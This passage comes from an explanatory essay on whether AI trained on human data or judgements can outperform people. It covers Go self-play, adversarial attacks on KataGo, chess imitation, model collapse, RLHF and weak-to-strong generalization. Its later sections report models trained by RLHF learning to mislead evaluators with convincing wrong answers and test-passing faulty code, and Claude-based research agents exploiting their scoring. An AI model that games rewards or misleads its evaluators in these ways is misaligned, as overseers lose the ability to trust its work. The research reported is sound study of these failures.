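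People still gave AlphaGo Zero the rules, the scoring method, the grid layout of the board, and the fact that rotating the board doesn't change a position's value. They also designed the search and the learning procedure. But they didn't tell it what good play looks like, which it learned from the rules and its own games.

### Why Go suits this method

Go has exact rules, so a program can work out what position follows from any move and who has won at the end. Simulating a game also takes little computation. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years.

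*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied AlphaZero, a more general version of the method, to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Both games meet the same conditions, but most human work does not. Mathematics comes closer. Tesauro had already observed that a program learning to trade may have only a fixed amount of market history to learn from, whereas a game program can generate as much experience as it needs.

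### How a weak player beat KataGo

Even in Go, a program that learns from self-play can have serious gaps. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, which learned in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero and was then the strongest Go program available to the public. The attacker practised against fixed copies of KataGo. It had access to the network's output for any position but not to its weights, and it made only legal moves.

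At first the attacker used something close to a loophole in the scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. This worked only when KataGo did little or no searching, and the team stopped it by preventing KataGo from passing until doing so could no longer change the result.

They then trained a new attacker against the repaired program. The attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games in which KataGo played without search. KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move, but the attacker still won 95.7% of games at that setting. Even at ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the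 game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it isn't a good Go player and loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional the win. Other people have since used the trick to beat several other leading Go programs.

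Tesauro's warning about games without dice may explain part of this. KataGo's strategy is far from horrible, but if such rings seldom matter when it plays itself, it has had little practice handling them.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, one new version had won all 50 of its games against the original attacker while examining only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against that version, which now examined 4,096 positions per move.

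*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 version. KataGo's developer then added positions from that attacker to the program's training, but another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version. KataGo was examining 65,536 positions per move in those games. People can easily handle all the positions that these attackers created.

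The defences have made attackers win less often and need more training for each win. Wang's team thought that with much more defensive training, the attack might take too much computation to be practical. But training KataGo to resist one kind of ring has not protected it against new kinds.

KataGo does outthink people at Go, judged by its results against opponents who are trying to play well. Those results are little guide to how it does against an opponent that looks only for its mistakes. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving vehicles could have dire consequences. The attack doesn't give people an easy way to defeat a cleverer machine, because the attacker needed fixed copies of KataGo and a great deal of practice against them. As far as Wang's team knew, no human player had exploited the weakness since KataGo's release in 2019.

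### What people learned from the machines

Human players have also improved by studying these programs. For 30 years, backgammon experts had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", a bold move that leaves a piece exposed. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis by TD-Gammon that favoured splitting the two rearmost pieces instead. A few top players tried it and did well in tournaments, so others could judge the move by its results instead of having to trust the program. According to Tesauro, slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play by 1995.

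Samuel had attributed his program's wins to memory, accuracy and speed. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best backgammon players, analysed dozens of TD-Gammon's games and wrote instead that "its positional judgment is far better than mine". He thought people could still do better in positions where they could calculate the answer.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to teach this kind of judgement to people. The researchers searched AlphaZero's network for patterns that might represent chess concepts. They checked that they could teach each concept to another AI program, and compared AlphaZero's games with human games to make sure the concept was new. Four top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the concepts, along with part of AlphaZero's search. All four performed better afterward.

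Four players are a small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with positions of this kind. But the grandmasters cannot have acquired AlphaZero's speed or memory in a study session, so if the improvement is real, they learned ideas that a person can understand and use. In that case, at least part of AlphaZero's advantage came from ideas that human players had not yet found.

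## A chess model that outplayed the people it imitated

AlphaGo began by imitating people, but it surpassed them only with the help of search and self-play. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a chess model could surpass people by imitation alone. They trained three models to predict the moves of weak players, and two of the models came to play better than anyone in their training data.

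### The experiment

The team started with about a billion games that people played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess website. They trained three models, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Lichess uses Glicko-2 ratings, which work much like Elo ratings, and an average player is rated about 1500.

Each ChessFormer is a language model with 50 million weights, tiny by current standards. It learned to predict the next character in games written as strings of text. Nobody gave it the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings, and it got no reward for winning. It had to infer where the pieces stood from the text alone. If it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

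To rate the models, the team had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, split among three difficulty levels. At a temperature close to zero, where a model nearly always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached about 1500. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues give the 1000 model's rating as about 1450. Even that lower figure is 450 points above the cap, which on the Elo scale corresponds to scoring about 93% against the best player in the training data. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap.

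The two successful models therefore learned from weak players and became roughly average ones. Their ratings are also somewhat indirect, because the team worked out Stockfish's own rating from games against other programs. But the result has a precedent in Maia, a family of networks introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) that predict the moves of players at different levels without any search. Zhang and Malach (2024) write in a blog post, also titled *Transcendence*, that the version of Maia that learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently plays at around 1500, and that this gave them the idea for the experiment.

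### Why exact imitation cannot beat the best player

Transcendence is the case in which a model trained only to imitate a group performs better than every member of it. Zhang and colleagues define it as

R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

Here fᵢ gives the probability that the i-th player makes each move in each position. The trained model is f̂, and R is the average reward over a set of test positions. The reward might be 1 for the best move and 0 for any other.

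Their first result is that exact imitation can never achieve this. Suppose the model has unlimited data and can learn any pattern, and that every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. Training then makes the model's probabilities equal to the average of the players' probabilities:

f̂ = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)/k

A player's reward is the sum of the rewards for each move, weighted by how often the player makes it. Averaging the probabilities therefore averages the rewards too:

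R(f̂) = (R(f₁) + R(f₂) + … + R(fₖ))/k

If three players find the best move 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, a model that plays moves in the proportions it learned from them finds it 40% of the time. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so this model can't beat the best player. ChessFormer avoids this limit because it doesn't have to play moves in those proportions.

### How low temperature turns imitation into a vote

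Temperature changes those proportions. The usual method is to raise each move's probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while lower temperatures make the most probable move even more probable.

Suppose each player finds the best move 40% of the time and makes each of six different errors 10% of the time. A model that samples from these probabilities also plays the best move 40% of the time. A model that always picks the most probable move plays the best move every time, even though each player it learned from is wrong 60% of the time.

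Now suppose the players still find the best move 40% of the time but all make the same blunder the other 60%. The blunder is now the most probable move, so a model that always plays the most probable move never finds the best one.

| Temperature | Best move played, six scattered errors | Best move played, one shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
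| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe sampling at low temperature as a majority vote among the players, though a move can win without a majority if it gets more votes than any other. Zhang and Malach compare it to a novice who plays in front of an auditorium of 1000-rated players and always makes the move they shout loudest. Most of these players blunder at some point in a game, but rarely all on the same move.

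The vote can work even when the model imitates only one player. If a player knows the best move but sometimes picks at random, a model of that player at low temperature leaves out the random moves. The vote can also work when every player has a bad habit, if the habits differ. Suppose one player makes error A 60% of the time, another makes error B 60% of the time, and both otherwise find the best move. The average is 30% for each error and 40% for the best move, so a low-temperature model favors the best move.

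In real chess, most positions after about the fifteenth move occur only once in the data, so the model can't choose a move by counting what players did in each position. It has to infer from similar positions what players would tend to do. Zhang and colleagues found that the network's internal representation of a game reflected who was winning, which suggests that the network had learned something more general than a list of positions.

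To find where the improvement came from, they also analyzed 100 games between the model capped at 1000 and Stockfish's easiest level. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. We would expect this if the lower temperature mainly helped the model avoid occasional serious blunders.

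### Why the third model failed

Zhang and colleagues think the model capped at 1500 failed to outplay the players it imitated because they were too alike. A player rated 1000 may be roughly a 1500 player who makes many random mistakes, so removing the mistakes leaves stronger play, but a 1500 player may not be a 2000 player with random mistakes. In positions common enough to measure, players' choices varied less in the data with higher rating caps.

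But that measurement covers mostly openings and endgames, and another explanation also fits the results. All three models ended up near 1500, which might be the limit for a network of this size playing without seeing the board. The variety of the data doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Training a larger network on the same games would help, because it should play better if size was the obstacle.

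The importance of varied errors is much better established than this one application of it. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, explains that averaging forecasts helps because the forecasters' partly independent errors cancel while their shared information remains. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites earlier findings that just seeing other people's predictions can make a crowd's opinions less diverse and its combined forecast worse. Much of what people write online responds to what others have written, so a model trained on it may learn from far fewer independent opinions than there are writers.

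Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. This supports the claim that low temperature removes errors. It is weaker evidence of transcendence because the test did not compare the models with the people whose writing they learned from.

### Two other ways to surpass a group

Voting doesn't help much on questions that most people get wrong. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the voting effect skill denoising and adds two other ways a model can outperform the people it imitates, skill selection and skill generalization. Three of the four researchers had worked on the chess experiment, so the paper extends that work rather than independently checking it.

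They tested all three modes on a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as who holds which job or comes from which country. The names were fictional, so the language model couldn't have already learned the facts. Simulated experts, each with some correct and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about the graph, and the model learned to predict their text.

In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the rest. After training on 100 such experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the right answer, while the other 80 give many different wrong ones. At a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed close to 20%, as the proof about exact imitation predicts.

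Skill selection depends on who writes about what. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's. On an equal mix of legal and medical questions, each scores 50%. If each wrote half the text on each subject, an exact imitator would also score 50%. But if the lawyer wrote 90% of the legal text and the doctor 90% of the medical text, the imitator would score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, even without a low temperature. The earlier proof that a low temperature is necessary assumed that everyone was equally likely to answer any question, which isn't true here.

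Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence between two such experts, a and b, requires

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

For each question, r is how well an expert answers, g is the share of the text on that question that the expert wrote, and E is the average over all questions. This means the better expert on a question must also tend to write more about it. In the experiment, experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the graph could together train a model to near-perfect accuracy if there were enough of them and they mostly wrote about what they knew.

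This condition can easily fail. Cunningham (2023) points out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that the people who talk most about conspiracy theories are often the least accurate, in which case selection would consistently choose the wrong experts.

Skill generalization means answering a question that no single expert could. For example, if one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that person was born, neither can say where the company's founder was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model on single facts and on up to 80,000 two-step facts, each within a single expert's knowledge. They then tested it on questions that required combining facts from different experts. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for guessing from simple associations. Varying the wording of the single facts raised its score to 37%.

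When the researchers let the model write out the intermediate step, it scored over 60%. But they note that this turns the task back into selection, because some expert knows each step. Without writing out the step, the model still generalized, but weakly, and their early tests suggested that a bigger model would do only a little better.

In related work from 2026, some student models surpassed the models that taught them. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) studied distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model, on simulated household chores described in text. At their best, two students solved 57.4% of the tasks that their teachers usually failed, and still solved more than 93% of those that the teachers usually managed. This happened early in training, when the students were correcting the teachers' mistakes faster than they were losing good behaviour. In *A Stronger Teacher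 Within* (2026), the student beat its teacher in most settings, but sometimes narrowly, scoring 36.2 against 35.3 in one mathematics comparison. These students learned from the teacher's guidance on their own attempts, so they did more than copy recorded examples. The studies make it more plausible that a student can exceed its teacher's level, but they do not repeat the chess result.

### Can prediction demand more than any writer has?

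Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. This argument for transcendence is broader and doesn't depend on votes. Someone can multiply the primes 101 and 103 and write "10,403 = 101 × 103". A model that has read only "10,403 =" must factor the number to predict what comes next. With large enough primes, no person could factor the product, although the writer only had to multiply.

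Much ordinary text has the same property. A model would have to predict an experiment's outcome to predict the results section of a scientific paper well. An author may also spend days on a paragraph that the model has to predict one piece at a time, with limited computation for each. Even human mistakes are difficult to predict. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which errors he will make, but need not be prone to them herself.

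*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an essay that defends the same view, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, an astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s. Brahe never found the laws that govern the planets' motion, which Johannes Kepler later worked out from Brahe's data. A model trained to predict the next entry in Brahe's journal would do better if it learned how Mars moves, even if Brahe didn't know.

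Readers who replied to Yudkowsky mostly accepted that human ability doesn't limit what the training rewards, but several disputed his claim that the model's task is "harder than being an actual human". Predicting all text perfectly is certainly harder than being a person, but that doesn't mean a real network will get close to perfect prediction, or pass the human level before it stops improving. The training penalty may keep falling for other reasons, such as better guesses about spelling and style.

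The evidence on planets is discouraging so far. The essay that uses the Brahe example acknowledges in a note that language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics. A model can apparently predict well from patterns in the data without finding the law behind them.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested another way to get better-than-human ability from a predictor. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that one could ask a sufficiently capable model what a person with great insight and wisdom would do. That person doesn't have to exist, as long as the model can extend what it has learned about real people. This depends heavily on how well the model generalizes, and in a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever suggested that inadequate generalization may help explain why models do better on tests than in actual use.

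The usual reply to these arguments is that imitation stays within what the group jointly knows. This is true of denoising and selection, where the best chess move or the correct fact was already in the data and the model only had to pick it out. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point, writing that their results offer no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise.

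For generalization, the reply depends on what it means for a group to know something. The group already knew the founder's birthplace if a group knows everything that follows from its members' beliefs, but Turing rejected this idea in his reply to Lovelace. That assumption would mean that mathematicians who agree on their axioms already know every theorem that follows from them.

Brahe's journal is a harder case for the reply because it records the sky as well as his beliefs about it. Cunningham compares two prompts. If someone asks a model where Venus will be on 16 June, it should answer as people would. If someone gives it the start of an observer's record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the best prediction is the planet's true position. A model could therefore contain a better theory than its sources but show it only when prompted in the right way.

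Cunningham distinguishes between beating the best single person on average over many questions and beating whichever person is best on each question. A model can do the first by removing people's errors and combining their specialities, but the second requires something that nobody had. He knew of no clear example of a language model doing the second by finding a pattern that people had missed. Such examples are hard to identify partly because many tests treat human answers as correct, so a model that improved on them would lose marks.

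### The supply of human text

Imitation also requires enough human writing. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) estimates that the indexed web holds around 400 trillion usable tokens (words or parts of words) of text. It argues that public human text cannot sustain the growth of language models beyond this decade. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites a forecast that developers will use up this text by 2028, or as early as 2026 if they train on it especially heavily.

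The forecast's early date has arrived, and models have continued to improve. The forecast was about the supply of text, so this improvement does not refute it. Developers can use private text, other kinds of data, or text written by models. The shortage still limits denoising and selection, because both improve with more independent writers, and a second copy of the same page adds no new opinion.

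### What happens when models learn from models

Text from models could fill the gap, and it is already mixed into the web whether developers want it or not. But training on it risks model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the output of the one before and gets worse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the best-known study of the problem found that rare events disappear from the data and the models' behaviour narrows.

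Suppose a model correctly gives some event a probability of one in a thousand and then generates 1,000 examples to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that the event appears in none of them. If it appears in none, the successor will probably leave it out of its own examples too, and later generations can't easily recover it. Low temperature speeds up this loss because it is designed to remove unlikely outputs. Removing them improved ChessFormer's moves, but in other subjects an unlikely output may describe an uncommon disease or express an unpopular opinion that is right.

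How serious model collapse is depends partly on how it is defined. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes that some papers use the term for a model that degrades until it is useless, but it uses the term for any model that does significantly worse than it would with the same amount of natural data. A model could easily collapse in this second sense and still be better than the one before it.

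*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable if models train only on synthetic data, but that developers can reduce it by keeping real data and adding to it in each generation. Critics of the more catastrophic predictions have objected that they assume unrealistic training. Discarding all earlier data is a good example, since developers can keep the human text they already own.

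*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) examines a more realistic case, in which new human data and model output are mixed together and nobody can tell them apart. It proves that, for data that follow a simple bell curve, the estimates approach the truth if and only if the shares of fresh real data in successive rounds add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition even though they shrink toward zero, but shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do not, because their sum never exceeds 1.

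Learning may still be very slow. As long as model output makes up less than half of the newly collected data, the estimate of the average improves at the same rate as with purely real data. Above half, the improvement can become arbitrarily slow, and the benefit of detecting and removing model output grows without limit as the data grows. Language is far more complicated than a bell curve, so the exact threshold may not carry over to language models.

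Model collapse is therefore weak evidence that a machine can't surpass its makers. AlphaGo Zero could improve by learning from its own games because the rules of Go determined who won each one. A model trained on another model's unfiltered text has no such signal to separate that model's errors from the rest of the text.

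## Models trained on human judgements

Text alone doesn't show which passages are good, but people can supply that information by judging a model's output. Judging takes less skill than producing, so a model trained on their judgements could surpass them. How far depends on how long those judgements stay reliable.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train machines on tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate. One was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. People can't easily demonstrate the flip because Hopper's body is so unlike their own, and it is hard to write a formula to score it. But anyone can watch two short clips and say which looks more like a backflip.

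Their method, preference feedback, runs three processes at once. As the robot moves about, reinforcement learning adjusts its behaviour to raise a predicted reward. The program picks pairs of clips from the robot's attempts, each a second or two long, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and its output serves as the predicted reward. The person therefore doesn't have to score every movement, and in these experiments people judged less than 1% of what the machine did.

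The reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If the totals for clips A and B are R_A and R_B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

P = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

The predicted chance P that the person picks A depends only on how far A's total exceeds B's. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Elo ratings similarly turn a gap between two chess players into a chance of winning. If the person picks A, the reward model's penalty is −ln P, which is 0.31 when P is 73%. If the person picks B instead, the penalty is 1.31, and training moves the two totals closer together or reverses their order. The team also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since they sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

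The team made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and flip again. On eight standard tasks for simulated robots, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the real reward. The results on Atari video games were more mixed. The program never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the same kind of training worked better with human judgements than with the game's own score. A program that drives at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely scores, but people gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking.

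### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models. They first trained models to imitate the short summaries that Reddit users had added to their own posts. They then collected nearly 65,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on these comparisons, and used reinforcement learning to train the language models to write summaries that the reward model scored more highly.

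The team ran its models at a temperature of zero, the kind of setting that had lifted two of the chess models above the players they copied. Judges still preferred the summary from the model trained only by imitation to the human one just 43% of the time. They preferred the summary from a model a tenth of its size, which had learned from preference feedback, 61% of the time. For a larger model trained on the same kind of feedback, with 6.7 billion weights, the figure was about 65% even after the team corrected for the length of its summaries.

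This is a modest case of outthinking people at one task, because ordinary Reddit users rather than professional editors wrote the human summaries. Being preferred to a human summary can also mean little. In a standard collection of news articles, the judges preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary. On the Reddit posts, though, simple copying did badly, and the judges gave full marks to 45% of the 6.7-billion-weight model's summaries and 23% of the human ones.

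In an earlier project, hired judges had approved summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor, so Stiennon and colleagues gave their judges detailed instructions and regular feedback. These judges came to agree with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so even careful people often differ about which of two summaries is better.

### When training exploits the reward model

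A reward model copies its judges' preferences imperfectly. One with 6.7 billion weights was biased toward long summaries. When people improved a summary and also made it shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

Training favours whatever scores highest, so it tends to find such errors. Suppose a reward model wildly overrates one summary in 1,000. If someone generates ten summaries and keeps the one with the highest score, the batch has a 1% chance of including an overrated one. With 1,000 summaries, the chance is 63%.

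Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect by training several models to different degrees against an early reward model. Light training produced summaries that people liked better. With harder training, the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising while people's actual preference fell, and eventually the model's scores were inversely related to what people wanted. Wiener's bottle factory failed in a similar way, by maximising a measure that no longer matched its owner's interests.

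The usual defence is to penalise the model for drifting away from its starting point:

reward = r − β ln(p_new / p_old)

Here r is the reward model's score, p_new is the probability the model now gives the summary, and p_old is the probability the original imitating model gave it. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. A summary that has become 100 times as likely loses 4.6β points, so its score must be at least that much higher to make up for the penalty.

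*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) examined the decline more systematically, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score at first rises with the square root of the model's distance from its starting point, then falls. Doubling an early gain therefore requires moving about four times as far. The height of the peak varied predictably with the size of the reward model.

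Collecting new comparisons during training also helps. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start, a program that played the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. Judges who see such rallies during training can mark them down, but new comparisons don't help if the judges can't tell that anything is wrong.

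### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested that case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method described above. The researchers chose two tasks with known answers so that they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes and could consult the passage. In the second, the model wrote a program, and students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

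| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, users' comparisons of chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs became barely more correct in all three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

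Before training, the model's arguments for a wrong answer were often easy to recognize as wrong, for example because the model defended one choice and then switched to the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its faulty programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed. In one pair of faulty programs, the one written after training passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the one written before training.

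The evaluators spent at least as long on the later outputs, so they hadn't become lazier. The problem came from rewarding what looks correct to people, not from reinforcement learning itself. When the team rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, and a detection method that spots deliberately sabotaged models almost perfectly did little better than chance on these.

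The experiment used small models, with about seven billion weights, and evaluators with more time would probably have caught more errors. One could also object that the reward in the programming test was easy to exploit, because it came from a program that ran only the two simplest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because it matched their evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as the evaluators matched one another. The chatbot comparisons are harder to dismiss, since developers commonly use such data to train and rate their models.

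### AI that out-persuades experts

The models in that experiment became more persuasive by accident. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI is when persuasion is the goal. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

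| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The team compared each shift with the shift among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics. The debaters, who included four world champions, lost even though they had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research.

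Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. Grandmasters had improved after studying AlphaZero's ideas, but the AI's advantage here was harder to learn because it came largely from speed. A debater wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 almost instantly. When the team limited the AI to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Samuel said his checkers program won through speed and memory, and that explanation fits this case better than it fits Go.

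In the fourth experiment, which used real money, people talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers typing to strangers, so the results may not apply to a courtroom or a conversation between friends.

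Winning at persuasion doesn't mean that the AI had reached better conclusions about British policy. The experiments also didn't test whether preference feedback had made the models persuasive. They are relevant to human judgement because the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with harmful aims could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

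### Weak teachers and stronger students

If machines come to know more than their judges, the judges will make many mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) asked in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* whether such flawed teaching could still be good enough. Nobody had a generally superhuman model to supervise, so they used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman machine.

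They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained the large model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done. The share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

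If the weak teacher scores 60, the student scores 80 and the ceiling is 90, the PGR is (80 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 20/30, or two thirds. A student that only matched its teacher would have a PGR of 0, and one that reached the ceiling would have a PGR of 1.

Students nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 sets of language questions, on topics such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its labels came from a model at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor. Changing the training to reinforce the student's own confident answers, even where they contradicted the labels, raised the typical share recovered to nearly 80%.

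The student could do this because it had already learned a great deal from its earlier training on text, so the labels mainly had to show it which task to do. It also did not copy many of the teacher's errors, and larger students copied fewer. With unlimited labels, a student trained only to match them would reproduce the teacher exactly, including its mistakes, and its PGR would be zero. The same limit on exact imitation applied to the chess models.

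The method worked less well elsewhere. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the weakest teachers, though it could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size improved the chess results. The student did worst at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap. An extra stage of training on the conversations, without the preference labels, added 10 to 20 percentage points. This weakness matters because preference feedback depends on this kind of prediction.

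Later studies have found similar limits. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the two models are closer in size, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to supervise a machine far more capable than people. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on images that differed in kind from the teacher's training data. The student did worse than its teacher in 11 of 19 cases with corrupted images.

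Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports the most striking improvement. Two of the company's researchers spent seven days on the most promising earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. A team of Claude-based AI agents then worked for five more days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. But Anthropic found that the agents had exploited the scoring in ways it hadn't anticipated, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results disappeared in production. The agents could also check their progress with a server that scored their attempts, but people supervising a superhuman machine may not have the correct answers needed to build one.

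### What the analogy leaves out

A small model differs from a human supervisor in ways that probably make these results look too good. Burns and colleagues point out that their student models had most likely been trained on questions much like the test questions, along with good human answers. A superhuman model might instead have learned its best skills through practice, without human examples, and weak labels might not bring those skills out. In one encouraging case, though, the team used an old image classifier to train a stronger model whose earlier training included no labelled pictures, and the stronger model clearly outperformed the classifier.

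Human mistakes may also be easier for a model to copy than the mistakes of smaller models. Language models spend most of their training predicting what people write, whereas GPT-4 was never trained to predict smaller models' errors. A superhuman model could learn to match its supervisors' labels by predicting what they would say, and so give a human-level answer even when it had a better one.

The experiment also gave the student no way to influence its teacher. The small model produced its labels before the student's training began, and Burns and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning that normally follows, in which a model is rewarded for winning approval. In Wen's experiment, models became better at getting wrong answers past their evaluators during that stage. Burns and colleagues leave to future work whether a reward model trained on weak labels would remain reliable when another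 model is trained to score well on it.

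## Mathematical models trained on answers a computer can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can train a language model with a checkable reward, which a program computes by testing whether an answer is correct. Confident wording can lead a human judge to accept a wrong answer, but it doesn't affect a program that compares the answer with the right one. The model still begins by learning to predict human text. It then practises on problems, much as AlphaGo Zero practised Go, and training can reinforce any method that works, including one nobody has written down.

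### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

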